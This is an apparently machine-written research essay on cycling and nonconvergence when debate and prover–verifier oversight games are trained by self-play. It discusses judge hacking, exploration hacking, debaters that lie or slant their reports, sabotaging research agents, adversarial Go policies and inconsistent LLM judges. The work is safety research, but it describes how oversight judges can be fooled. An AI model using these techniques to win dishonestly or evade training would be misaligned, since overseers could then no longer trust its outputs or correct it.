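# Strategy cycling and nonconvergence in self-play training of oversight games

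## Oversight games and the assumption that training converges

An oversight game is a method of training AI systems in which a weaker judge assesses the claims of stronger models, and the models earn reward for convincing it. Such games are part of scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI on tasks too hard or too long for people to check directly. The two main forms are debate, a zero-sum game in which two models argue before a judge, and the prover–verifier game, in which a prover tries to convince a verifier that is usually trained at the same time to accept only correct claims. Researchers hope that honest play wins, so that training makes models honest, in the sense that they argue for what they take to be true.

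This hope depends on honest play being the game's equilibrium (roughly, a point where no player gains by changing strategy) and on training reaching that equilibrium and staying there. Most of the theory concerns the first condition. The second is less secure because two learners that keep adapting to each other can circle an equilibrium for as long as training lasts, and a model's honesty could then rise and fall.

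### Why a weak judge might be enough

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) points out that no human player could have told the program AlphaZero which move to make next in Go. AlphaZero still reached superhuman strength by playing against itself, because it is easy to check who has won a finished game. The three researchers would like to use self-play for tasks such as drafting a legal contract, where a misplaced comma can cost millions and it would be too expensive to have experts read every draft a model produces in training. If two models disagree about whether the contract is right, they can narrow the dispute to a few sentences, and a person needs to judge only those. Under the paper's assumptions, the number of human judgements stays constant however long the document is.

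Complexity theory has theorems showing that a weak verifier can check a single, far more powerful prover, but they do not apply when the checking relies on human judgement that nobody can write down as a formula. Competition between two provers can make efficient checking possible again in such cases.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) originally proposed debate in *AI safety via debate*. Two models see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, and then a human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. Suppose the question is where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice replies that the passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until it reaches a statement the judge can assess and the losing side has no reply left. The judge never needs a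 full list of the merits of Alaska and Bali, because each debater picks the line of argument that hurts the other most. The method depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they treat whether this holds in any given setting as an empirical question.

More recent experiments use a simpler round. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback) by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), one player writes a solution to a mathematics problem and a critic argues that it is wrong. A weaker model with frozen weights then votes eight times on whether the solution's answer is correct. If six votes favor the solution, its writer receives a reward of 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25.

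Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) built an even simpler prover–verifier game in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*. Each round uses a small image, a grid of red and blue cells containing a single plus sign. The verifier has to decide whether the plus is blue but can look at only part of the grid, so the prover sends it coordinates. The prover is rewarded whenever the verifier answers yes, whether or not the plus is blue. Its best strategy is to send the location of the blue plus if there is one, and otherwise the location of the patch that looks most like one. A good verifier looks there and answers no if it doesn't find a blue plus.

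Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, applied the idea to language models and grade-school mathematics. Each round first trains a small verifier to predict which solutions are correct, then trains a larger prover against it. The prover is prompted to be either "helpful", and rewarded for correct solutions that convince the verifier, or "sneaky", and rewarded for incorrect ones that do. The training needs problems with known answers, and it measures the correctness of answers as a stand-in for honesty.

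### The vocabulary, in one small game

Suppose a writer has to hide an error in one of a report's two chapters. A checker has time to read only one chapter and wins if the error is in it.

*Self-play* means training a model against copies of itself or against other models that learn at the same time. Here, a single model might play both writer and checker and learn from both sides of every game. A *best response* is the strategy that scores highest against a given opponent strategy. For example, if the checker always reads chapter one, the writer's best response is to put the error in chapter two. A *mixed strategy* chooses among several actions with fixed probabilities, as when the checker tosses a coin to decide which chapter to read.

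A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. In this game, the equilibrium is for both players to choose a chapter by coin toss. Each then wins half the time, and neither would gain by favouring one chapter. A strategy's *exploitability* is how much more an opponent can win by playing the best response to it than by playing at equilibrium. If the checker reads chapter one 70% of the time, a writer that always uses chapter two wins 70% of games instead of 50%, so the checker is exploitable by 20 percentage points.

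In a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, one player, the leader, commits to a strategy first, anticipating the best response of the other, the follower. A checker that had to publish its reading plan in advance would commit to choosing what to read by a coin toss, because the writer would exploit any bias.

The same game shows that players may not reach an equilibrium even when one exists. If the checker starts out favoring chapter one, the writer shifts to chapter two, the checker follows, the writer shifts back, and so on. Each change is a sensible response to what the opponent was doing at the time. Whether the swings die out depends on the mathematics of the learning rule, discussed later.

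### Where convergence enters the argument

Irving and colleagues hypothesized that optimal play in debate is honest and that self-play can approximate optimal play, though they did not claim that any model would play perfectly. They explicitly hoped that some version of gradient descent (the step-by-step adjustment of a network's weights) can find approximate Nash equilibria, and that training is stable around them. They treated whether near-optimal play is still honest as a separate question. A training run could therefore fail to find or stay near an equilibrium, or it could reach near-optimal play that is dishonest.

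"AI Safety via Debate" cites the success of self-play in Go and other games as evidence of stability, but there was no known theory at the time explaining why self-play should converge. The paper also sketches how training could go wrong. Both debaters learn to be honest, and along the way they learn to point out flaws. Once neither lies, they forget how to expose lies, so one of them can go back to lying and win for a while.

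Seven years later, the assumption had become a formal step in a larger argument. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular use. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the work, for instance by producing false results. Their four key claims are that training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game, that at such an equilibrium the system is wrong in at most a small fraction of cases, that continued training keeps the error rate low once the system is in use, and that the setting can tolerate the remaining errors. (They define honesty as giving correct answers, which differs slightly from arguing for what one believes.) The second claim applies to the trained system only if the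 first is true.

A footnote defines convergence as the model weights converging towards policies that play the equilibrium strategy. This definition is demanding because it concerns the last iterate, the strategy the model holds when training ends. An equilibrium that appears only in the time average of the strategies held during training would not satisfy it. A further footnote explains that the equilibrium is over whole policies, and that training has reached it when neither debater could raise its expected payoff by adopting a different policy.

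The evidence they ask for is much weaker than the definition requires. To show that training has reached a *local* equilibrium, where no small change helps either player, they propose checking that further training brings diminishing returns and that the outputs look roughly reasonable. Neither check rules out a cycle. In a zero-sum game, the win rate against the current opponent can stay roughly constant while both strategies keep changing, and outputs sampled during an honest phase of the cycle will look reasonable.

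The step from local to global equilibrium needs more support, and they acknowledge the gaps. As weak evidence, they note that equilibria can be computed efficiently in games small enough to write out as a table, but they acknowledge that debate is not such a game. They think the main obstacle is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain high-reward strategies so that training will not reinforce them. One of their suggested tests is to hold Alice fixed and train Bob further against her. If her reward does not fall much, that is evidence against exploration hacking. This test comes close to measuring exploitability, and it seems to me a better check for convergence than either of the two observations they list under that heading. They list whether training reliably reaches equilibrium at all as an open question.

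*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) sets out in full the protocol that the sketch referred to. Alice breaks a claim into subclaims, and Bob assigns probabilities to them. Under certain conditions on the arguments, Alice answers almost all questions correctly in every approximate Stackelberg equilibrium with Alice as leader. The guarantee therefore covers training methods that converge to such equilibria, but the proof does not supply such a method. It shows that there exists a Bob who can keep a dishonest Alice in check and needs only moderately more computation than she does. However, the procedure that constructs this Bob requires the true answers at every step, so nobody can run it.

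They advise updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that Alice always learns against a near-best response. They add that trainers can measure success by Alice's expected payoff. That works only if Bob is near a best response, since a dishonest Alice also scores well against a Bob that can no longer find errors. Kirchner and colleagues, whose game has the verifier as leader, also concede that they have no formal guarantee of finding the equilibrium efficiently with neural networks, and settle for an approximate local one.

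A different response is to change the game. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, designed a protocol in which honesty is a dominant strategy for both debaters, meaning that it is the best policy whatever the opponent does. They say that training for this kind of equilibrium is much more stable and tractable in practice than training for a Stackelberg equilibrium. There is good reason to expect this, since no change in the opponent can make lying better than honesty. But a change in the opponent can make lying equally good. The protocol guarantees that an honest debater with the truth on its side can win (with overwhelming probability, in Bob's case), but a lie can also win against an opponent that has stopped checking. The reward then no longer favours honesty, and the forgetting that Irving and colleagues described could still set in.

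### Four ways to miss the honest equilibrium

In cycling, players repeatedly return to earlier strategies during training because each change by one player lets its opponent do better by changing too. In the standard example, a debater returns to an old lie once the other debater can no longer refute it. Honesty falls while the lie succeeds, but training then rewards the other debater for relearning the refutation, and honesty recovers.

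There is no such recovery from one-way drift into judge hacking, which means winning by exploiting the judge's errors rather than by being right. If the judge never changes and the opponent has no effective reply, a trick that works once keeps working, and training reinforces it. Kenton and colleagues think this is probably the default result of debate training unless something restricts the players. In their early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem. Such a run may well converge to good play in the game defined by the flawed judge, which differs from the game in the proofs.

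Sometimes the players settle on strategies in which the messages carry no information, which this report calls collapse to an uninformative equilibrium. Anil and colleagues found several versions of this failure. In one, the prover sends nothing useful and the verifier ignores it. Neither gains by changing strategy alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. In another, the prover has to commit first. It wants a "yes" whatever the correct answer is, and the verifier would use any informative message to answer correctly, so the prover does best by revealing nothing. Of the eight orders of play they compared, only the two in which the verifier commits first, before seeing the problem, guarantee that every equilibrium is a sound way of checking proofs.

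Last, the model may not learn at all if the reward is too noisy or responds too little to better arguments. Kenton and colleagues saw something close to this when they trained a critic with the help of correct answers. The critic learned slowly, and they suspect that the judge was too noisy and responded too little to arguments. Exploration hacking could have a similar effect, because training cannot reinforce a counterargument that the model never tries. A flat curve from such a run looks much like the diminishing returns that Buhl and colleagues would accept as evidence of convergence.

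### What the final checkpoint can tell us

Developers deploy a checkpoint, which is a model's weights saved at one moment in training, usually a late one. If honesty cycles during training, what can we infer from the honesty of the final checkpoint?

Suppose a debater's share of honest answers swings between 60% and 95% during training. If the run stops near the peak, the model passes its tests, but it would fail them if the same run stopped somewhat later. The test result is accurate for the weights tested, at least on similar questions, but it gives little evidence about the training method or how the model would behave after another thousand steps.

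Oversight games are meant for tasks where trainers have no correct answers to compare against. Kenton and colleagues note that trainers then cannot easily measure accuracy to choose a good checkpoint, and have to rely on the algorithm converging to a stable and desirable policy. They must infer from theory alone that the model is honest, because the equilibrium is honest and training is assumed to have reached it. If training cycles, that assumption is false and the inference fails.

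The difficulty continues after deployment in the scheme that Buhl and colleagues describe, which keeps training the system by debate while it is in use so that its error rate does not drift as its tasks change. If the original run had converged, this further training would help keep the system at the strategy it had reached. If the run was cycling between strategies, the same updates could move an honest checkpoint into the next dishonest phase while people are relying on its work.

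## When no single way of arguing beats all others

Even if each new version of a debater beats the one before it, the newest version may lose to an older one. In chess, the newest version would generally beat all its predecessors, but some games work like rock-paper-scissors. Paper beats rock, scissors beat paper and rock beats scissors, so a player who always switches to the winning reply soon returns to their first move. Strategies that form a loop like this are called non-transitive. Whether a debater's honesty can rise and fall during training depends largely on whether the judge's decisions create such a loop among ways of arguing.

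### Separating skill from cycles

Most contests are partly like chess and partly like rock-paper-scissors. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) showed how to separate the two parts. In a symmetric zero-sum game, both players choose from the same strategies and one player's gain is the other's loss. Each pair of strategies v and w has a score φ(v, w), which is positive if v tends to beat w and changes sign when the two swap places. A convenient score is the margin, v's chance of winning minus its chance of losing.

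In a transitive game, every strategy v has a rating f(v), and its score against another strategy w is the difference in their ratings, φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w). In a cyclic game, every strategy's scores average zero over the whole pool, so a strategy that beats some opponents must lose to others. Balduzzi and colleagues proved that every symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive game and a cyclic one. In the transitive part, each strategy's rating is its average score against the pool. Subtracting the difference in ratings from each pair's score leaves the cyclic part. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026), which uses this split to model preferences in language-model training, proves that no other split fits the two definitions.

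Self-play assumes that a version that beats the previous one also beats all the earlier ones. This holds in a purely transitive game, where the strategy that does best against one opponent does best against all of them. The choice of training partner then hardly matters, although an evenly matched partner still helps because a player learns little from opponents it always beats. The cyclic part of a game can make self-play's assumption false.

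Elo ratings, which chess players use, cannot represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Elo gives each player one number and converts the difference between two numbers into a chance of winning. If A is the favourite against B, and B is the favourite against C, then A's number must be higher than C's. Elo therefore makes A the favourite against C, even if C wins every time they meet. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) treats Elo games as the standard example of a fully transitive game and places real games somewhere between fully transitive and fully cyclic.

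Many oversight games are asymmetric because the two players have different moves, as with a critic and a writer or a verifier and a prover. Balduzzi and colleagues leave GANs out of their theory because GANs are asymmetric too. One remedy is to have each player play both roles and add up the results. *Consensus Multiplicative Weights Update* (2021) instead extends the split to games with two distinct roles, where the transitive part is the sum of a score for each player's strategy.

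### An invented example

Suppose debaters have three ways of arguing. In honest argument (H), a debater defends what it believes to be true. In overwhelming detail (O), it supports a false claim with more details than the judge can check. In emotive attack (E), it discredits its opponent instead of addressing the question. Suppose also, with made-up win rates, that H beats O 60–40, O beats E 70–30, and E beats H 60–40. The table gives the margin of each row's strategy over each column's.

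| | against H | against O | against E |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | 0 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| O | −0.2 | 0 | +0.4 |
| E | +0.2 | −0.4 | 0 |

No pure strategy is an equilibrium here, since each one loses to another. The equilibrium is a mix in which all three strategies break even, because otherwise a player would gain by using the better ones more often. H beats O by 0.2 and loses to E by 0.2, so it breaks even only if O and E are equally common. O beats E by 0.4 and loses to H by 0.2, so it breaks even only if H is twice as common as E. The mix is therefore 50% H, 25% O and 25% E.

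In general, H's share is O's margin over E divided by the sum of the three margins, here 0.4 / 0.8, or 50%. The numerator does not involve H. If honest debaters get better at cutting through detail, so that H beats O 70–30 instead of 60–40, the margins sum to 1.0 and H's share falls to 40%, while E's rises to 40%. This happens because detail becomes less attractive to debaters, and detail is the strategy that beats emotive attack.

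Improving H against E does raise H's share, to about 57% if E's advantage shrinks to 55–45 and toward two thirds as the advantage approaches zero. Once the judge is good enough for H to beat E, even by 51–49, the share jumps to 100%, because H then beats both alternatives and the only equilibrium is for both players to be honest all the time. O still beats E, but the three strategies no longer form a loop.

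The original table is mostly cyclic. Average margins give honest argument (H) a rating of 0, overwhelming detail (O) +0.07 and E −0.07, leaving a cyclic margin of 0.27 on each pair. The cyclic part accounts for 89% of the sum of squared margins. O has the highest rating, even though H is twice as common at equilibrium. If every pair meets equally often, an Elo model fitted to the results predicts that O beats H 53–47, but O loses 40–60. The model also predicts the wrong winner for H against E.

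The ratings also depend on who is in the pool. Adding an identical copy of O brings H level with O in the ratings, although neither strategy has changed. Leaving a strategy out is worse, because a researcher who tested only H and O would see honesty winning 60–40 and might reasonably conclude that it is the stronger strategy. Balduzzi and colleagues point out more generally that a strategy that looks beaten may belong to a cycle nobody has fully observed.

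### Strict and mixed honest equilibria

An equilibrium is strict if any player who changes strategy alone does worse. In the improved version of the example, where H beats both O and E, honesty is a strict equilibrium. If a debater then uses emotive attack in 5% of its debates, it earns less in those debates than in its honest ones. The reward therefore favors a return to honesty and doesn't encourage cycling near a strict equilibrium.

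Training may reach honest argument indirectly. Against an opponent that always uses E, honest argument wins only 51% of debates while overwhelming detail wins 70%, so a debater would probably turn to detail first. But the best response to detail is honest argument, which is also the best response to itself.

The original table has two separate problems. The first is that players may cycle through the strategies without settling. The second is that even if they settle exactly at the equilibrium, the resulting model still argues dishonestly in half of its debates, and the reward does not favour honesty because all three strategies earn the same. The debate safety case of Buhl and colleagues relies on the claim that the system is rarely wrong at equilibrium, which can fail in a game like this even if training converges perfectly. A better optimiser would not fix this second problem, so developers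 would have to change the judge or the rules until honest argument beats each alternative.

A fully honest equilibrium requires honest argument to win more than half the time against *every* rival, not just on average. If a judge strongly favours honesty over nine kinds of deception but slightly favours a tenth kind over honesty, the game has no fully honest equilibrium.

### How much debate theory guarantees

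The theorems on debate avoid the loop by assuming that the judge, or the human judgement it consults, reliably settles the small question to which the debaters narrow their dispute. If the honest debater can always steer the dispute to such a question, no style of argument beats it when it is defending a true answer. Honesty is then an equilibrium, though not necessarily a strict one, because other strategies may do just as well.

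*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that no single way of arguing beats all others in one of the main protocols, the doubly-efficient debate of Brown-Cohen and colleagues. In this protocol, one debater, Alice, works through a long computation whose steps may involve human judgement. At each step she reports the probability that the next bit is a 1. Her opponent, Bob, can challenge any report. The judge then checks that report by sampling, and Alice loses if it is too far off. If Bob never challenges a report, the final bit is the verdict.

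The original guarantee is that when Alice's claim is true, she has a strategy that wins with probability at least 2/3 whatever Bob does. It does not determine how many other strategies win as often. Holland and colleagues consider an Alice who estimates each probability honestly and then nudges it up or down by a small amount Δ, choosing the direction according to another fact she wants to convey. In their example, the debate is about whether a bridge is unsafe. Alice establishes that it is, but chooses evidence that also points to neglected maintenance, which nobody asked about.

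They prove that if Alice's slant Δ is below 1/(16d), where d grows with how sensitive the answer is to small errors, her chance of winning against an honest Bob stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the computation's own chance of answering yes. The same bounds apply to an Alice who adds no slant. The information a slanting Alice conveys on the side grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, where T is the number of steps, until there is nothing left to reveal, but a larger slant eventually gets her caught.

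The slant is tiny. In the least sensitive case the theorem covers, d is 150 and Δ must be below 1/2400, so Δ²T reaches 1 only after nearly six million steps. The bound hides a constant factor, so this is a rough guide at best, but the result is more informative about the structure of the incentives than about a practical danger. Alice is reporting numbers she knows are slightly off, which is dishonest in the sense used here, and the reward does not reliably punish it. But she is not winning with a lie about the bridge, and the verdict remains about as accurate as before.

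So the honest optimum in this protocol is closer to a plateau than a peak. Cycling requires a change of strategy that gives a debater an advantage, and no change does so on a plateau. But training also doesn't correct a model that drifts between winning strategies, and Holland and colleagues note that even a slight side interest can then determine which one a debater uses. While the model drifts, its opponent may lose the ability to refute some lie, as Irving and colleagues described, and a cycle can then begin.

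Holland and colleagues propose a partial repair that also lets Bob object if Alice's errors over the last W steps lean persistently in one direction. With this check, an unslanted Alice who is right still wins with probability at least 3/5, while an Alice whose slant is at least 1/(d√W) wins with probability at most 1/150. W must exceed 256 for the check to catch any slant that was previously safe, and a larger W means more work for the judge. Smaller slants still get through, and a slant that keeps changing direction might too, because its signed errors would cancel out when the check averages them.

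### Do language-model judges have consistent preferences?

The judge is often a language model, and researchers have tested whether such judges rank answers consistently. They usually take three or more answers to the same question, ask the judge to compare them in pairs, and count how often its preferences form a cycle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested for non-transitive preferences using answers from trios of language models to the AlpacaEval instructions, a varied set of everyday requests. They showed the judge each pair in both orders to offset any preference for the first or second answer. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, preferences were non-transitive on 4% of instructions when the three models differed clearly in quality and on 8.5% when they were close. With the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo,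 the rate was 21% to 23% for every trio.

Both judges are several generations old, and a stronger judge would presumably do better. But an oversight game deliberately uses a judge weaker than the players, and GPT-3.5-Turbo was weaker than most of the models it assessed. Much of its inconsistency came from the order of presentation, which affected over 96% of instructions. GPT-4-Turbo still produced some loops on instructions where order didn't affect its preferences.

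Other studies report similar results, although their definitions differ too much to compare rates directly. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) found contradictions in 15.2% of groups of four or five responses with a Llama-3.1-70B judge. Most of these involved ties, for example when the judge rated A equal to B and B equal to C but preferred A to C. Using the judge's underlying probabilities instead of its stated verdicts cut the rate to 4.4%. *Who can we trust?* (2026) found that rates of cyclic preference varied widely between judges and correlated closely with a separate estimate of how unreliable each judge was.

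Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, had four judges compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. When the judges assessed coherence, only 0.8% to 4.1% of trios of summaries formed a loop, but between a third and a half of documents had at least one. For fluency, one judge had loops in two thirds of documents. Eight summaries make 56 trios, so even rare loops can affect many documents. If loops were scattered at random, a rate of 0.8% would put at least one in about 36% of documents, and the judge with that rate had them in 33%. For the judge with the 4.1% rate, random scatter would affect about 90% of documents, but the loops fell in only half of them. On that judge's worst document, loops made up 30% of trios, more than the 25% that coin tosses would produce. Some clustering is expected, because one odd verdict can create several loops. Gupta and Kumar consider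 the loops sparse, and found that repairing them did not reliably bring the rankings closer to human ones.

A debater in training can exploit a loop in the judge's preferences only if the loop recurs. Loops that appear at random average out over thousands of debates and only make the reward noisier. In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of consistency: whether a judge contradicts itself within one set of comparisons, and whether its final ranking changes from one run to the next. Neither implies the other, so a judge could in principle have exactly the same loop in every run, which debaters could learn to exploit.

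Fixed loops can arise when a judge weighs several qualities at once. Suppose a judge compares three arguments, H, O and E, two at a time and prefers whichever is better on at least two of three criteria. On accuracy it ranks H above O above E, on length O above E above H, and on vividness E above H above O. Each ranking is consistent, but H beats O, O beats E and E beats H. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) looked for this pattern in language-model benchmarks, treating measures such as accuracy, running time and output length as votes on which model was better. It concluded that cycles are widespread when both accuracy and efficiency count.

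Scoring each answer separately removes the loop, because answers are then compared only by their scores. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) makes this point about scores such as the average rating. Separate scoring is of limited use in debate, where the judge's opinion of one side depends on what the other side has said. The same paper found that judges that reasoned step by step before comparing two answers were more accurate but less transitive, and Xu and colleagues also saw more non-transitive preferences with such reasoning. Making a judge more accurate therefore does not guarantee that its preferences will fit into a single ranking.

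Xu and colleagues also provide the strongest evidence against worrying about these loops. When they averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences among 20 models over all instructions, they found no loops. Win rates differed only slightly from what a rating would predict, such as 72% where consistency implied 68%. The averaged preferences are the relevant ones because training responds to average reward.

However, none of those 20 models had been trained to beat the others in front of that judge. They differed mostly in general quality, which is the transitive part of the game. Strategies chosen for their rhetoric can produce mostly cyclic payoffs. In *Debate to Deceive* (2026), 450 debates between language models using three fixed rhetorical strategies gave a payoff table that was 87% cyclic by squared size, close to the 89% of the invented example.

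### Do cycles disappear as players improve?

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposes that games of skill share the shape of an upright spinning top, where height represents skill and width represents how many non-transitive strategies exist at that level. At the bottom are the few strategies that lose to almost everything. The middle is very wide because there are many styles of mediocre play, and each loses to some other style. The shape narrows again towards the tip because the best players have few weaknesses for a particular style to exploit. Czarnecki and colleagues found this shape in nine real games.

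They also proved that the middle can be enormous. If players can send each other enough information through their moves before the result is settled, strategies can use early moves as a code to identify each other, then win or lose according to any chosen table of results, including one that forms a giant loop. Go contains a loop of at least 2^1000 strategies. Debate seems to allow the same trick, since debaters exchange a lot of text and can usually still lose on purpose in their last turn. Nobody would choose to play these strategies, and their existence is little evidence about which strategies training finds. It matters more for training whether the top really narrows near the strategies of a strong debater.

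A Go program trained by self-play can reach superhuman strength and still lose to an opponent trained specifically to beat it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. They froze a copy of KataGo and trained an adversary to beat that copy, using about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's own training. Their first adversary had won by getting KataGo to end the game too early. After they added a rule to prevent this, a second adversary won by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo often estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until a move or so before the capture. This second adversary won over 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting.

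The same adversary that beats KataGo loses to human amateurs, and KataGo beats any amateur who plays normally. Wang and colleagues present this loop as evidence against the idea that Go becomes mostly transitive at high levels of skill. The loop is still compatible with the spinning top, because KataGo is further from the tip than everyone thought and perfect play would have no such weakness. But trained debaters will not play perfectly either, so similar loops could arise among them.

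The rules of Go decide who wins, so there is no judge to deceive, and this loop comes entirely from a gap in one player's understanding. A debate could therefore have non-transitive strategies even with a flawless judge, if the honest debater fails to spot some kind of false argument that a much weaker debater would spot.

To correct this weakness, KataGo's developers began 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which the ring trick was under way. The original adversary soon lost all 50 test games against an updated version that used little search. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of games against the updated program at a superhuman setting, still by capturing rings.

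*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. The first was to continue training KataGo on adversarial positions. A newly tuned adversary beat the December 2023 version in 65% of games, and a different adversary used a new trick to win 91% when KataGo searched fewer positions per move. The second defence alternated between training KataGo against the current adversary and training the adversary against the new KataGo, for nine rounds. The final KataGo beat all the adversaries it had trained against, but a fresh adversary using less than 5% of its computing power won 81% of games. That adversary won only 4% when KataGo searched eight times as many positions per move, so the defence had some effect. The third defence used a different type of neural network, and the resulting system lost 78% of games to a ring attack.

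It was easy to defend against any one fixed adversary, but not against the next one. A debater that has learned to refute every lie in its training may similarly struggle with new lies, and testing it on the training lies would not reveal this.

Yet the nine rounds were not a cycle. Tseng and colleagues played every adversary against every version of KataGo and found that each side could generally beat its opponents from all earlier rounds. The adversaries kept finding new variants of the ring and did not return to old ones that KataGo could no longer beat. Tseng and colleagues attribute KataGo's results against earlier adversaries to its training data, which still included games from every previous round, so it kept training against tricks that its current opponent no longer used.

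## How learning rules circle an equilibrium

When ways of arguing beat one another in a loop, training can cycle, but whether it does depends on how the players learn. Common learning rules circle the equilibrium even in games much simpler than rock-paper-scissors, and the mathematics is easier to follow in those games.

### The smallest game that rotates

In a simple example game, each player controls a single number. The first player chooses x to minimize the product xy, and the second chooses y to maximize it. The only equilibrium is x = y = 0, where neither player can change the product alone.

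Suppose both players learn by gradient steps, each moving their own number a little in the direction that currently helps them. The first player lowers x when y is positive and raises it when y is negative. The second raises y when x is positive and lowers it when x is negative. If they move at the same time with step size η, x becomes x − ηy and y becomes y + ηx.

Starting from x = 1 and y = 0, the second player raises y. Once y is positive, the first player lowers x, which reaches zero about when y is at its largest. Because y is still positive, the first player keeps lowering x below zero. The second player then lowers y, and the players continue to circle the equilibrium.

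After one step the squared distance from equilibrium is (x − ηy)² + (y + ηx)², or (1 + η²)(x² + y²). Every step therefore takes the players further from equilibrium. With η = 0.1, the squared distance grows by 1% per step, and after 100 steps (about one and a half loops) the players are 1.64 times as far away as they were at the start. Smaller steps slow the outward drift but don't reverse it. The distance grows by about 37% per loop when η = 0.1 and by about 3% when η = 0.01.

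In continuous time, the limit of infinitely small steps, x² + y² stays constant and the players trace a circle. Bailey and Piliouras (2019), in *Multi-Agent Learning in Network Zero-Sum Games is a Hamiltonian System*, compare this kind of learning to a weight on a frictionless spring. One player's strategy corresponds to the weight's position and the other's to its momentum, and the distance from equilibrium stays constant, as the spring system's energy does. Simultaneous steps spiral outward because each one moves along a tangent to the circle and so ends outside it.

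The spiral disappears if the players take turns, so that the second player sees the new x before moving. The quantity x² + y² − ηxy then stays constant, which keeps the players on an ellipse when η is below 2. With η = 0.1, their distance from equilibrium varies by only about 5% around the loop. *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* (Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras, 2019) proves a general version for games of this form in which each player controls many numbers. If the step sizes are small enough relative to the payoffs, the strategies stay bounded and keep returning close to where they started. Taking turns therefore prevents divergence, but the players still never reach the equilibrium. It is common when training neural networks because it saves memory.

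### The same rotation in a minimal GAN

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of a generator, which produces artificial data such as images, and a discriminator, which learns to tell the artificial data from real data. *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) reduces this to an example called the Dirac-GAN, with one parameter per player. Every real data point is 0, and the generator always outputs the number θ. The discriminator gives any number x the score ψx, where a higher score means "more likely fake".

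If θ is positive, the discriminator raises ψ to give the fake a higher score, and the generator lowers θ to reduce that score. When θ reaches 0, the generator's output is perfect, but ψ is then at its steepest and pushes θ below 0. The discriminator then has to reverse its slope, and the cycle repeats.

Mescheder and colleagues proved that θ² + ψ² is constant in continuous time and that simultaneous steps move the parameters away from the equilibrium at any learning rate, unless they start there. When they trained the two players in turn, the parameters followed stable cycles. They attribute the problem to the discriminator having no incentive to flatten its slope once the generator is right. Similarly, the reward of a verifier that meets only honest provers does not depend on how it would treat a lie.

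Giving the discriminator a fixed number of extra updates per generator update doesn't by itself make the Dirac-GAN converge. It only changes the speed of rotation, or makes training unstable if the steps are too large. This bears on Brown-Cohen and colleagues' advice to use extra updates to keep Bob near a best response. The Dirac-GAN's discriminator has no best response to approach unless θ is exactly 0, because a steeper slope always separates real from fake better.

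GAN training converges in some cases. Near an equilibrium, its behaviour depends on the eigenvalues of the Jacobian, a matrix that records how each player's gradient changes as either player's parameters move. An eigenvalue's imaginary part gives the speed of rotation. A negative real part pulls the players inward, and a positive one pushes them outward. The xy game has eigenvalues ±i, so the players rotate around the equilibrium without being pulled inward or pushed outward.

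With eigenvalues −a ± bi, simultaneous steps converge only if the step size η is below 2a/(a² + b²). If b = 1 and a = 0.01, the limit is about 0.02, so a game with a little friction can still cycle or diverge at ordinary learning rates. Mescheder and colleagues report that earlier work showed GANs converge locally when the data spread smoothly over the whole space. Natural images probably occupy only a thin slice of that space, and the friction can then be tiny or zero. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline* (2025) derives the same circular motion for a newer GAN loss. Penalties on the discriminator's slope, which a later section covers, restore local convergence.

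### Recurrence and outward drift

Every game with finitely many strategies lacks friction, as the xy game does. A player's expected reward is the average of what its strategies earn, weighted by how often it uses them, so the gain from shifting weight between strategies depends only on the opponent's mix. If the opponent plays its part of an equilibrium in which both players use all their strategies, every strategy earns the player the same reward, and it has no incentive to adopt the equilibrium mix itself.

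Most theorems about learning in such games concern a family of rules called follow-the-regularized-leader. Each player scores every strategy by the total reward it would have earned so far, then plays the mix with the highest average score after subtracting a penalty that discourages putting all the weight on the leading strategy. With one standard penalty, each strategy's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score. This rule is called multiplicative weights. In continuous time it becomes the replicator dynamics, in which a strategy's probability grows at a rate equal to its reward minus the player's current average reward. Another penalty gives a form of gradient ascent.

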